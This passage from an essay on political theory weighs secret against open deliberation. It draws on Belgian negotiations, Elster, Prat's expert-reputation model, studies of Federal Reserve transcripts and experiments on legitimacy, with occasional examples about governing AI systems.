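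Parkinson, Mansbridge and six other political theorists tell the Chicago story in the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (2012), a book about how whole societies deliberate. They argue that who takes part affects what is discussed, and that a process generates no democratic legitimacy for those it excludes. In Chicago, publication came too late to include anyone, and people who objected would have found a discussion of parking in the minutes of the experts' meetings. They needed to know the agenda while the decision was still open, and to have someone listen to them.

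The same case gives more support to publication as a way of finding mistakes. The objectors saw the flaw as soon as they knew the decision, because they had knowledge that the experts lacked. Mill gives a reason to expect this in an argument from *On Liberty* (1859) that Pitseys quotes. He argues that silencing an opinion deprives people of the chance to give up an error if the opinion is true, or of the clearer understanding they would gain from answering it if it is false. Parkinson, Mansbridge and their co-authors give another example from Nepal, where rural women who collect wood can tell which parts of a forest someone has disturbed. When new practices let the women contribute to policy, they corrected professional foresters' errors.

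But outsiders can correct only the errors they can detect. A reader with the data can redo a calculation, and a neighbour can spot the trouble with a building site. The researchers' most important judgement was that licensing had no political chance. A member of parliament might have known that this was wrong, but the judgement appears in neither the framework nor the memo, so she could not have corrected it. To catch errors of this kind, outsiders need to know the reasons for rejecting the other options.

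### What printed reasons leave out

Suppose that the ministry published its reasons for the framework, and that all of them were true. A reader might still not learn:

- which options the participants dropped early, and why;
- who was in the room, including people who advised without signing anything;
- who paid for the work;
- who disagreed with the conclusion, and about what;
- which reasons moved people although nobody wrote them down.

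Pitseys saw some of this as a political adviser in the negotiations over Belgium's sixth state reform, which ran from June 2010 to December 2011. Four of the eight parties had called for a federal electoral district, in which Dutch-speaking and French-speaking voters across the country would together elect 10 to 25 per cent of the federal representatives. Newspapers discussed the idea at length, and the other four parties never explicitly rejected it. Yet it disappeared without any discussion among the negotiators.

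By one participant's account, the best-connected negotiators kept the proposed district off the agenda. When it did come up, one of them could end the discussion by saying "twenty-seven", the number of newly elected Flemish nationalists. Supporters would begin with "my party wants", which everyone understood to mean that they would not fight for it. No list of official reasons would include any of this, because the negotiators never formally decided against the district. Another participant might remember this differently, and a published agreement would not help settle which of them was right.

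An attentive reader can learn a good deal about the origins of the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems* from the preface and a note on the chapter's first page. The chapter is an interesting case because its authors have thought hard about openness.

| Question | What a reader can find | What a reader cannot find |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part? | Two conferences, at York in 2009 and Harvard in 2010; the co-authors; nine York contributors who are not in the book | Which Harvard participants did not become co-authors |
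| Who paid? | The British Academy, two University of York funds and a Harvard centre | How much each of them gave |
| Who disagreed? | A statement that each co-author, writing alone, would have put the arguments somewhat differently | What they disagreed about |
| Which options did they drop? | Their published objection to treating the state as the centre of all deliberation | Proposals that they abandoned between drafts |
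| Which unwritten reasons mattered? | Nothing direct | All of them |

A careful reader could narrow some of these gaps by comparing the joint chapter with the chapters that several co-authors wrote on their own for the same book. Other gaps are harder to close. The co-authors say that theorists with quite different views of democracy could adopt their approach, and that its goals are fairly uncontroversial when stated generally. Readers can't tell from the text whether they chose that generality because it is correct or because it was as much as eight people could agree on.

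These gaps hardly matter in a work of political theory, because readers can judge the argument without knowing how the authors arrived at it, and nobody has to obey it. They are more serious in a text that governments adopt, particularly the omission of abandoned proposals. Readers can test the arguments for a rule, but they cannot easily reconstruct the alternatives its drafters considered.

### A closed part in an open system

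Theorists who take a systems approach to deliberative democracy would object to judging legitimacy by a single meeting or document. They argue that no forum could deliberate well enough on its own to legitimate most of what a democracy decides. In their view, people should judge the deliberative system, meaning the whole set of forums, open and closed, through which a society discusses an issue. According to Dean et al. (2019), this approach now predominates among theorists of deliberative democracy.

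In a system, one part can make up for another's defects. Parkinson, Mansbridge and their co-authors point out that activists who exclude their opponents sometimes develop ideas that would not have survived elsewhere and that can later improve public debate. They also cite closed-door negotiations on sensitive matters, blind peer review, and limits on what a jury may hear, all of which restrict discussion in one place to get a better result overall. On this view, the researchers may talk privately all winter and the adviser may read their memo in private, as long as other people can examine and dispute the results.

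This is the best case for being content with published reasons, and it fits how people work, since hardly anyone thinks in public from the start. But an official could use the argument to excuse almost any secret by saying that some other part of the system will put things right. The chapter warns against assuming that every part of a system must be doing some good, and it says that a lack of publicity often limits how well people can deliberate. It also says that a system must not systematically exclude any citizens without a strong justification that those excluded could reasonably accept.

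One source of advice can also weaken another. When British health authorities set up citizens' juries, small panels of people chosen roughly at random, the panels deliberated fairly well but weakened the advocacy groups that already spoke for patients. A private memo could similarly make a public consultation matter less, even though the consultation stayed open. An adviser who already has four clear pages from people she trusts may skim the forty public submissions.

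### When objections come too late

The systems argument depends on people being able to contest the result while it can still change. Suppose the governments had published a draft of the framework on 1 September and adopted it on 1 November. A small charity might need three weeks to notice the draft, a month to work out what the question about stopping a release would do, and another month to agree on a position with its allies. It would be ready in late November, after the framework had been adopted. A company with a policy department would have the same formal right to object and could respond within a week.

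After adoption, the text quickly becomes harder to change. Companies appoint staff to answer the questions, and a government that wants to reword one has to persuade all the other governments. Similarly, a hospital can reconsider a site after announcing it, but probably won't once it has poured the foundations. Officials can still receive objections at that stage and reply politely to each, but they are unlikely to change the text.

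Even a timely objection may do no more than block a proposal. In British Columbia, a citizens' assembly of near-randomly selected members spent many weekends over a year studying electoral systems and chose one, which then went to a referendum. This was a serious public contest, because voters could reject the proposal. But the province's Green Party had campaigned for a different reform, and a voter who preferred that one could not get it by rejecting the assembly's choice. Similarly, critics of the reporting framework might defeat the question about stopping a release without bringing licensing back. People can revive an option only if they know it existed, and it helps to know why it lost.

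The contestability that Cohen and Suzor want from AI companies requires time, organisation and independent information. It also requires some separation of powers, so that the company does not rule on every complaint against itself. Without an established route for objections, groups spend much of their effort just getting a hearing.

An AI company might hold a citizens' assembly on how its chatbot should discuss elections, then publish the recommendations and its reasons for accepting half of them. The public would learn more from this than from the result alone, but the company chose the question and may have left out anything that threatened its revenue. It also decided which recommendations were feasible. Cohen and Suzor add that a consensus can hide the exclusions that made it possible, so a published report of broad agreement may be least informative about the people who were never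 likely to agree.

Cohen and Suzor give a reason to value the right to object after a model's release for its own sake. People keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so the group of people it affects keeps changing. Someone harmed by a new use two years after release could not have attended an assembly before the launch, however open it was. Early inclusion therefore cannot replace the right to object afterwards. Cohen and Suzor argue from democratic theory and do not measure whether companies that face more objections make better decisions. They also say that people should not be able to contest every AI system to the same degree.

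### Publicity at the price of worse discussion

All four reasons so far treat openness as a means to something else, so if people turned out to reason better in private, a defender of closed meetings could claim some of the same benefits. Pitseys wants to rule out this argument. He thinks publicity should be kept, even though he grants that an audience can make negotiators stubborn and fond of slogans, and admits that the Belgian negotiators could not have found common ground without treating each proposal as something to read and delete.

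Pitseys first argues that closed negotiations have the same faults as open ones. Negotiators who eat together and work late into the night form a small society with its own audience, and a proposal that does not fit the group's shared story fails, as happened with the federal district. They may concede a point because they are tired, or in exchange for an advantage to their party. Secrecy is also never complete. Information leaked so often during the Belgian talks that some documents were given a different spelling mistake in each copy to identify the leaker. The leaks made the public suspicious but did not provide enough information to judge the talks. Pitseys concludes that nobody can establish which setting produces the better discussion.

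Pitseys then asks who is entitled to decide what "better" means. People reasonably disagree about what good deliberation is and how much it matters compared with other things. Negotiators who meet in private because they will reason better there have settled that disagreement in their own favour, and the people they exclude cannot contest the terms. For Pitseys, the case for publicity rests on political equality, whether or not publicity improves deliberation.

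Someone who accepts second-order publicity will answer that citizens could debate those terms beforehand and review the process afterwards. Pitseys replies that outsiders cannot tell whether the negotiators kept to the terms, and do not know where to look when they review the process. The Belgian case supports him. The newspapers were still debating the federal district after the negotiators had dropped it, so public debate could hardly correct the decision.

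The argument about equality is stronger than the argument about quality. Closed discussions have faults, so secrecy does not guarantee good discussion. But those faults do not show that closed and open discussions are equally bad, and one negotiation is not much evidence either way. Still, equality does not clearly require open proceedings. Citizens might, as equals, choose to let negotiators talk privately, provided they can find out afterwards which options the negotiators dropped and who wanted them dropped. Pitseys allows that secrecy may be justified when it helps people build alliances and work out policies without harming anyone else's equal political rights, though he says this point needs further work.

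## How an audience changes what deliberators say

Pitseys doubted that anyone could establish whether people deliberate better in public or in private, and he based his case for publicity on equality instead. Other scholars have tried to find out. Philosophers have described several ways an audience might improve or spoil a discussion, and economists have formally modelled some of them. Researchers have also studied an unusually good natural experiment that began in October 1993, when most members of the committee that sets American interest rates learned that transcripts of their private meetings existed and that outsiders would probably get to read them.

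### The civilizing force of hypocrisy

An audience might improve a discussion without making anyone in it a better person. The political theorist Jon Elster called this "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" in his essay *Deliberation and Constitution Making* (2012, first published in 1998).

Elster thinks that an audience affects what people say, whatever they privately want. Suppose officials hold a public hearing on the AI reporting framework. A lobbyist for a large company wants them to drop the question about stopping a model's release, because an honest answer would embarrass her employer. She can't say that in front of an audience, because people expect speakers at a hearing to appeal to general principles and to argue rather than bargain. She says instead that the question would burden small firms. If she had meant to threaten that the company would move abroad, she now warns that investment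 might leave.

A month later the officials propose to exempt small firms. The lobbyist dislikes the question as much as before, but she can no longer make her original objection. If she raises a different one, she will look like an opportunist. Elster calls this a consistency constraint. A speaker who adopts an impartial argument because it suits her can't easily drop it when it no longer does.

The last step is that people may come to believe what they say, since that is one way to end the discomfort of repeatedly saying things they don't believe. The lobbyist, for example, may come to care about small firms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a gentler version from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who thinks people already have moral principles and having to argue in public reminds them to apply those principles.

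The claim about belief is the most speculative of the three, but the argument doesn't depend on it. In the example, the officials got a fairer rule even though the lobbyist's motives didn't change. Elster thinks a few impartial people in the audience can be enough, because others will imitate them out of self-interest, particularly when nobody is sure who the impartial ones are. The audience may not need to be large either. The political theorist Claudia Landwehr, quoted in Steiner's *Public openness of deliberation* (2012), suggests leaving the doors "ajar", so that a committee does not play to a crowd but an interested citizen, journalist or researcher can still walk in.

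An audience filters out only the selfish arguments it recognises as selfish, and a well-paid lobbyist can usually find a respectable principle that favours her client. Elster also wrote that although an audience makes people talk in the language of reason, it tends to replace impartial motives with passionate ones.

### Changing one's mind in front of people

James Madison took part in the convention that drafted the American constitution in 1787, which met in secret. He thought that members who had committed themselves publicly at the start would later have felt they had to hold their ground to be consistent. In secret, he said, a member kept an opinion only as long as he believed it was right, and remained "open to the force of argument".

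Elster and Madison describe the same pressure to stay consistent with what one has said in public. It holds a lobbyist to a fair-minded statement she made at a hearing, and it would equally hold a researcher to a mistake. This pressure helps when people's first public statements are better than what they privately want, but it does harm when they would have reached a better view after more discussion.

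Madison's worry therefore looks more serious for the five strategy researchers than for the lobbyist. One of them says that a licensing scheme has no chance in parliament, and two weeks later a colleague points out that a similar scheme for medicines passed against the same opposition. In a closed room she can say that she hadn't thought of that, but if the discussion is public, opponents of licensing have been quoting her for two weeks, and changing her mind will look like weakness or like pressure from a funder. The political scientist Daniel Naurin concluded that "public deliberation" is close to a contradiction in terms if deliberation means changing people's preferences and publicity forces them to know what they want and stand by it.

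That seems too strong, because people do sometimes change their minds in public. Madison was also only one participant describing one convention, and there was no open convention with the same delegates to compare it with.

Simone Chambers, another political theorist, distinguishes three effects of publicity. In the Socratic effect, speakers who expect criticism look for the best reasons they can. In the democratic effect, they look for reasons a wide and varied public could accept. In the plebiscitary effect, they choose crowd-pleasing reasons, which may be shallow or manipulative. In private, one of the researchers might argue that licensing will fail because a junior party in the coalition depends on votes from a city full of software firms. That reason is specific and can be checked, but it is awkward to say in public. In front of an audience, the same researcher might instead say that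 licensing would stifle innovation, a reason that suits any audience but explains very little.

Chambers argues that all three effects can occur in the same meeting. An audience of other specialists would probably bring out more of the Socratic effect, and a television audience more of the plebiscitary one, so we learn more from knowing who is likely to be watching than from knowing whether the meeting is public.

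### Advisers with reputations to protect

Economists have studied the same problem through career concerns, which are experts' interest in looking good to future employers, voters or colleagues. Economists usually expect employees to behave better the more their employer knows about them. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that this expectation can be wrong when the employee is an expert, and that the result depends on what the employer sees.

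Prat's abstract example can be retold as a story about a city that hires bridge inspectors. Half the bridges are faulty and half the inspectors are good, but no inspector knows which kind she is. A good inspector's instruments detect every fault but give random readings on sound bridges. A bad inspector's instruments give random readings on all bridges. If all inspectors report what their instruments show, bad ones are right half the time and good ones three-quarters of the time, so on average 5/8 of reports are right.

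Now suppose that the city reads each report and later learns the true state of the bridge. If the bridge turns out to be faulty, an inspector who reported a fault is good with probability 2/3, while one who called it sound must be bad. If the bridge turns out to be sound, the probability that she is good stays at 1/2, whatever she reported. Reporting a fault never makes an inspector look worse than calling the bridge sound, and sometimes makes her look much better, so she reports one whatever her instruments show. The reports are now right only half the time, and because they are all the same, the city can't use them to tell good inspectors from bad ones.

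If the city learns only whether the inspector was right, but not what she reported, the incentive disappears. A correct report raises the probability that she is good to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. She looks most competent by being right, so she follows her instruments, and the reports are again right 5/8 of the time.

It is hard to imagine a city knowing that an inspector was right without knowing what she said. Prat's example of investment funds is more natural, because investors see the returns all the time but the holdings only occasionally. In both cases, letting outsiders see the consequences of an expert's action improves her behaviour, but letting them see the action itself can make it worse, because she says what they already expect a clever person to say.

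The result holds only if ability matters more in one situation than in the other, as it does with faulty bridges, and the expert cares about her reputation. The simple version also requires that she not know how able she is, but Prat found that if she has some idea, the pull towards conformity weakens but does not disappear. Other models predict the opposite distortion, in which experts who are confident of their ability take contrarian positions to show it off.

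Even letting an audience see how experts' decisions turn out can do harm. In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden point out that it pushes experts towards the answer most likely to be correct, which is a poor choice when one kind of error does far more harm than the other. Suppose one bridge in ten is faulty, and an inspector finds a weak warning sign. To protect her record, she might report that the bridge is sound because it probably is, although the city would prefer her to close it.

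Prat's inspector wants to look competent, whereas the representatives in a 2007 model by the political scientist David Stasavage want to look loyal. Each knows more about a policy than the people she represents, who are unsure whether she shares their interests. Suppose a union's delegate learns that the wage clause her members want would close the plant. In open talks, the members can hear whether she demands the clause. A delegate who had sold out to the employer would not, so she demands it to show her loyalty. When representatives care enough about reputation, the incentive to pander prevents them from passing on what they know, as Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) summarise the result in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*.

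Behind closed doors, the members see only the final agreement, which many delegates produced together, so no single delegate loses much by speaking honestly, and what she knows about the plant can influence the outcome. But a delegate who really has sold out is equally protected. Closed doors are therefore better when the main danger is that the public lacks information, and open doors are better when the main danger is that representatives are disloyal. Closed doors don't completely remove concerns about reputation, because outsiders can still draw conclusions from the decision. Iaryczower and colleagues cite work by Gilat Levy showing that people who vote in secret may still vote strategically for this reason.

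### Five experts and a first speaker

Committee members are also tempted to agree with whoever spoke before them. Able experts tend to agree because they are looking at the same facts, so an expert who disagrees with a respected colleague risks looking less able. Being wrong alone also looks worse than making the same mistake as others.

A small calculation shows what this could cost. Five experts must answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a licensing bill could pass. Each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and the majority decides. At least three of them will be right with probability

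10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

The group is right 83.7 per cent of the time, although no member is right more than 70 per cent of the time. If an audience makes the other four copy the first speaker, the group is right only as often as she is, 70 per cent of the time. Observation then improves the group's accuracy only if it also makes the first speaker prepare so much harder that she is right more than 83.7 per cent of the time.

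Two of the five members copying the first speaker is enough to do the damage. Those three votes form a majority, so the independent views of the other two can't change the result.

| Members who copy the first speaker | Majority right if each expert is 70% accurate | Majority right if each is 75% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 89.6% |
| One | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Two or more | 70% | 75% |

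Suppose that being watched makes every expert work harder and raises individual accuracy from 70 to 75 per cent. If one member copies, the group is still slightly more accurate than it would be unwatched, at 84.4 per cent against 83.7. If two copy, it is much less accurate. So a modest gain from preparation can outweigh a little conformity, but not much.

Assuming independence makes copying look more harmful than it often is. If the five experts have all read the same mistaken forecast, they will make the same error whether or not anyone copies, so copying does less harm. Our five researchers share an office and a reading list, so their judgments are probably not fully independent. The calculation also leaves out persuasion, which is the main purpose of deliberation. An expert who changes her vote because the first speaker gave a good argument has not copied anyone, although an observer may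 be unable to tell the difference.

### The Federal Reserve before and after 1993

The Federal Open Market Committee closely matches this example. It has 19 members, 12 of whom vote at a time, and it meets eight times a year to set the main American interest rate. Each meeting has two important rounds. In the economic round, members present views of the economy that they have spent weeks preparing. In the policy round, the chair first says what the committee should do, and the others respond.

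Staff had taped the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and had kept typed transcripts. Members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterward, and most learned of the transcripts in October 1993, while Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed it would do the same with new ones. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, had told Congress that the discussion depended on people being able to float "half-thought-through" ideas, and that publication would leave a record of bland pronouncements.

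Researchers could therefore compare what the same people said before and after they began to expect readers. *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) was the first study to do this. It covers 72 meetings held between 1989 and 1997 and records when a member voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposal. After 1993, members were less willing to disagree, both about the interest rate and about the "bias", the committee's view of which way the rate might move next.

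They had good reason to study what members said instead of how they voted, because the voting record leaves out much of the disagreement. Meade (2005) found that only 7.5 per cent of votes over those years were dissents. In the discussion, voting members voiced disagreement about the rate 11.8 per cent of the time and about the bias 19.1 per cent of the time. Members without a vote that year disagreed about the rate 19.3 per cent of the time.

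A before-and-after comparison is weak because the economy also changed. If there was less to disagree about in 1995 than in 1990, dissent would have fallen anyway. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, tried to address this by comparing newcomers with veterans, concentrating on the 19 people who were serving when the news broke. They used software to count words, questions and numbers in the transcripts and to sort each member's remarks by topic. All the members faced the same economy, but newcomers had more to gain from impressing outsiders, who knew less about them. If reputation was behind the change, newcomers should have changed more.

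The table gives the average changes and the extra change for a newcomer compared with a colleague who had 20 more years at the Fed. All figures are percentages of the average before November 1993. Brackets mark results that are not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Per member, per meeting | Economic round, average change | Policy round, average change | Policy round, extra change for newcomers |
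|---|---|---|---|
| Words | (+9.5) | +29.9 | (+17.3) |
| Separate statements | (−10) | −15.7 | −33.7 |
| Questions | (−2.5) | −29.4 | −52.1 |
| Numbers mentioned | +53.2 | +44.6 | +77.8 |

In the policy round, members spoke less often but at greater length, asked fewer questions and cited more figures. They seem to have begun reading out prepared remarks. These changes were largest among newcomers, who also covered a narrower range of topics in that round and became less likely to use the language of dissent. In the economic round, however, newcomers raised a wider range of topics than before and used more data, which suggests that they had prepared more.

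Openness therefore had both the benefit its supporters expected and the harm its critics expected, in different halves of the same meeting. To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence by whether others later took up the topics they raised. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 1.6 to 12.4 per cent, depending on how the researchers compared speeches. The researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

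There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. After 1993 the Fed lightly edited the transcripts, which could have removed short interjections and made the meetings look more scripted than they were. It's not obvious, though, why editing would affect newcomers more. The finding about dissent is also fragile. When the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's record of who disagreed, newcomers did not differ significantly from veterans, and the software's result was no longer statistically significant when they sorted the speeches into 70 topics instead of 40.

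One of their checks raises another doubt. They repeated the analysis with an invented transparency date, October 1990, and found almost no significant effects. But newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic round was 47.5 per cent around the fake date and 48.1 per cent around the real one. The researchers attribute the first figure to noise, and they may be right. Still, the similarity seems to weaken the case that newcomers' greater use of numbers shows harder work. The drop in questions is more convincing, since it was about twice as large around the real date as around the fake one.

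Influence is also a questionable measure of quality. Greenspan might have taken up a newcomer's topic because it was important or because the discussion was now going into the record. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that monetary policy improved.

In the newest study, Iaryczower and colleagues address that gap. They use deliberations from 1970 to 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy, looser or tighter money, given the state of the economy. There is no record of which policy was right, so they infer it from a statistical model of how well-informed and poorly informed members would behave. They then estimate what members would have recommended under openness and under secrecy. Members were more likely to be right under openness when the economy needed looser money, and under secrecy when it needed tighter money. Overall, they were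 more likely to be right when outsiders could see what they said.

Like Meade and Stasavage, they find that dissent fell after 1993. The governors in Washington conformed more for the sake of their reputations, while the presidents of the regional banks conformed less. The larger change was that members hid their leanings towards loose or tight money, because they wanted to look competent and unbiased. This closely resembles Elster's hypocrisy, though he didn't have this setting in mind. The members may have kept their prejudices, but having to conceal those prejudices led them to recommend better policies.

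Hansen and colleagues and Iaryczower and colleagues both find a net benefit from openness, but for different reasons. Hansen and colleagues attribute it to preparation, while Iaryczower and colleagues doubt that preparation matters much at the Fed, where every member has a strong staff. Their estimate depends on a long chain of assumptions, including that some members are experts who always know the right answer, so it would be unwise to treat the question as settled. Still, the best available estimate suggests that openness made the committee better, although a reader who knew only about the fall in dissent would probably have guessed the opposite.

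Secrecy did not make the committee a gathering of equals either, since people can defer to the first speaker even when no outsiders are watching. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025) built a new dataset from transcripts of meetings between 1966 and 1990, all from before the discovery. UT Austin's article *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) cites the chair's unusual power to explain why members who disagree so often present a united front.

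### Lobbyists, activists and parliaments

Central bankers argue about technical questions and rarely have a personal stake in the answer. Elster's argument was about people who do have a stake, and the evidence on them is less favorable to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union already appealed to the common good in private and referred to their own interests more in public. The sociologist Nina Eliasoph found something similar among activists, who talked about justice in private but about themselves in front of an audience.

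Lobbyists can have more reason to appeal to the common good in private than in public. A lobbyist alone with an official has to give the official a reason to act, and "it would help my client" isn't one. In public, her own members are also listening, and they want to hear her fight for them. In both settings she says what her most important listener wants to hear, and in private that listener may be more demanding. Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer likewise found public-spirited argument in little-known European Union committees. This doesn't show that private lobbying serves the public, because an official may hear excellent arguments about the common good from only one side.

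Parliaments allow a more direct comparison, since the same members often debate the same bill in a closed committee and then in an open chamber. Jürg Steiner and three colleagues made such comparisons in *Deliberative Politics in Action* (2005) with a scoring system called the Discourse Quality Index. Coders rate each speech on, among other things, how fully the speaker justifies a demand, whether she appeals to the common good, and how much respect she shows for others' demands and counterarguments. Broadly, public debates scored better on justification and appeals to the common good, while closed ones scored better on respect.

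Chambers's distinctions fit this fairly well, since speakers gave more reasons in public and listened more in private. But the two settings differ in more than their audience. A committee is smaller, its members know each other, and it usually meets before the parties have fixed their positions. By the time a bill reaches the chamber, members may have little reason to listen. The index also measures only the discussion, which can be respectful and still lead to a bad law.

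Edmund Malesky, Paul Schuler and Anh Tran ran an experiment in Vietnam's National Assembly to separate the effect of an audience from other influences, described in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (2012). They chose delegates at random and had an online newspaper publish profiles of them, including details of what they asked ministers in parliamentary question sessions. On average, the publicity did not change how these delegates performed. But where internet access was widespread, so that more people could see the profiles, the profiled delegates took less part in the sessions and were less likely to return to the assembly.

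Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than anything from the Fed. But it comes from a one-party state, where delegates who embarrass a minister risk more from the party than they could gain from voters. Publicity made the delegates more cautious because the people with power over them did not want hard questions. Democracies have milder versions of the same problem, for instance when a public advisory body relies on funding from the ministry it criticises.

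### What carries over to advisory groups and research teams

Standing advisory committees resemble the Fed in that their members are named experts with careers outside the committee, and the chair often speaks first. Publishing their transcripts would probably also lead members to prepare more and ask fewer questions, with the largest effects on junior members. The Fed percentages shouldn't be applied to other committees, because they come from 19 people, one chair and a five-year publication delay. A live broadcast would let lobbyists and journalists react to a remark the same afternoon, and the Fed studies can't show what effect that would have.

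Hansen and colleagues suggest publishing the parts of a process where people report and closing the parts where they explore. They point to the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose members spend one day in free discussion and the next reading out prepared statements. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, with an eight-year delay, but not of the first. Elster similarly recommended that constitutions be drafted in closed committees and then debated openly.

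A research team is less like the Fed. Its members don't cast votes, and they have usually done most of their preparation in writing before they meet, so an audience has less to add. An audience might also discourage them from voicing half-formed ideas, which matters more for them because such ideas make up much of a research discussion. On the other hand, the five researchers have no staff of economists. If they tend to be careless about evidence when nobody will check it, the benefit that Iaryczower and colleagues thought negligible at the Fed could be considerable.

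Prat's distinction suggests that outsiders should learn how an adviser's past judgements turned out, but need not hear every remark she made while forming them. This is harder to apply to strategy research. The Fed's members eventually find out what happened to inflation, but once the researchers had dropped licensing as hopeless, nobody tried it, so nobody will find out whether they were right. Where outsiders can't observe consequences, an adviser's reputation depends on whether she sounds as if she understands politics, and in many circles calling an ambitious scheme hopeless gives that impression. The group could publish some forecasts that will come true or not by a fixed date, so that outsiders could at least score those.

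Opening the discussion would also change the record outsiders hoped to read. In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) model people who contribute to a public good partly to look good. Making them visible reduces free riding, but it also makes their behaviour a poorer guide to what they value. A transcript has the same problem when the speakers know it is being kept. If open proceedings are meant to show which reasons persuaded people, outsiders may instead get a full record of the reasons people were willing to give in public. They would still learn who was present and which options came up, which is more than anyone could learn from the researchers' memo.

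Finally, people in a closed room are still an audience for one another, as Pitseys saw in Belgium. The youngest of the five researchers may think that licensing could pass, but the director who will decide on her contract has just called it hopeless. She has to worry about her career whether or not there are minutes. Having an outside reader might even help her, since a record of her disagreement could be useful later if the director turns out to have been wrong.

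## Whether people accept decisions made behind closed doors

Even if a committee reasons better in private, the people affected by its decisions may not accept them. Governments often open their meetings hoping to win that acceptance. After Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty in the early 1990s and French voters nearly did, the European Union began publishing ministers' votes and broadcasting some of their meetings. The political scientists de Fine Licht and Naurin (2010) write in *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* that too much else was changing to tell whether this persuaded anyone. Experiments can better isolate the effect of openness by randomly assigning people to read different accounts of the same decision, then measuring perceived legitimacy or something close to it.

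### Fair treatment and unselfish deciders

The social psychologist Tom Tyler and others who study procedural justice have found that people accept a decision more readily when they think the procedure was fair, whatever the outcome. People look for impartiality, respectful treatment and a chance to have their say. Suppose a city refuses to let two shopkeepers put tables on the pavement. One gets a form letter, while the other talks to an official who listens and explains the refusal. Tyler's research suggests that the second shopkeeper will accept the refusal more easily.

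Openness could make people more willing to accept a decision, both because it lets them see that the procedure was fair and because many people regard openness as part of fairness. But nothing on Tyler's list requires an audience, and the shopkeeper doesn't need to watch anyone else's hearing. Letting people watch may even make them less willing to accept the decision. De Fine Licht and Naurin cite evidence that people react worse to having a say with little influence than to having no say at all. They suspect that watching officials without being able to influence them is frustrating in the same way.

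The political scientists John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse reported in *Stealth Democracy* (2002) that many Americans do not want to follow politics closely, but do want decision-makers who are not serving themselves. If that is right, a closed meeting should bother people mainly when they suspect the participants' motives. The public might then accept more privacy from the five strategy researchers than from a company's lobbyist. But it would have to know that the researchers were unselfish, which is hard to establish about people it has never heard of.

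### The school conference

De Fine Licht and Naurin, with Peter Esaiasson and Mikael Gilljam, tested several degrees of openness on upper secondary students. The students read about a school conference where student and teacher representatives met the principal to settle the rules on mobile phones in classrooms and on students' right to make formal complaints about teachers. Each student read one of five versions and rated how fair the procedure was.

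| Could students watch? | Did the representatives explain their reasons afterwards? | What the student read of the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes, by web camera | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes, by web camera | Yes | An extract in which people gave reasons and conceded good points |
| Yes, by web camera | Yes | An extract in which people made demands and threats |

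In *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues asked students to judge the fairness of conferences held behind closed doors or with a camera present. Students rated the closed conference least fair when the representatives gave no reasons for their decision. When the representatives explained their decision afterwards, a closed conference did about as well as one with a camera. The camera made a difference only when students read an extract of respectful argument. The study concludes that decision-makers can gain a good deal of acceptance just by carefully explaining decisions they made in private.

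This is the best experimental support for the view that published reasons suffice, at least for acceptance. But every version with a camera also included reasons, so the experiment didn't test what people think of an open meeting when no reasons are given. De Fine Licht and Naurin's account identifies which differences were statistically significant but doesn't give their sizes. It also doesn't list the bargaining extract among the versions that the respectful one outperformed, so it doesn't support the claim that students preferred watching respectful argument to watching bargaining.

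The researchers also wrote the extracts themselves, and real meetings are usually duller. Collins, in *Does the Meeting Style Matter?*, avoided that problem by showing people short clips of actual American school board meetings. Some people saw a meeting where the public did not speak, some saw one where it did, and some saw one where the board also gave a reasoned reply. The clips with public participation increased viewers' trust in local officials. Every group could see its meeting, so openness alone can't explain the difference. The result fits Tyler's account better, because viewers saw officials giving other people a hearing.

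### Decisions people would rather not know about

In another experiment, de Fine Licht gave ordinary citizens newspaper articles about a painful decision by public health care authorities to stop paying for in vitro fertilisation and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. Some articles described doctors making the decision and others described politicians, with or without advice from a panel of citizens. A control group read only about the decision itself.

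The control group trusted the health care institutions most, significantly more than even the people who read a favourable article about a process with citizen participation. De Fine Licht and Naurin explain this with the psychologists Alan Fiske and Philip Tetlock's idea of a taboo trade-off, an explicit exchange between things that people think nobody should compare, such as money and human life. Most people know in a general way that health services have limited budgets, but reading about someone applying the limit is unpleasant and makes the trade-off harder to ignore.

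That explanation is plausible, but the control group differed in another way. Nobody told its members that the decision had been secret, and they read nothing about who made it, so they had no particular doctor or politician to distrust. People may therefore trust an institution more when they don't think about its procedures, which is different from approving of closed ones.

De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that openness does less to increase acceptance when a decision trades off human life or well-being. Her doctoral thesis, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, draws on five experiments and finds that openness can even reduce acceptance in such cases. It also finds that giving people mainly the justification for a decision can work as well as, or better than, more demanding kinds of openness. Regulating dangerous technology sometimes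 involves the same kind of trade-off, since a regulator has to decide how much risk of death to tolerate for how much benefit. Explaining that decision honestly might make the regulator less popular, even if the reasoning were good.

### Telling people that the talks were secret

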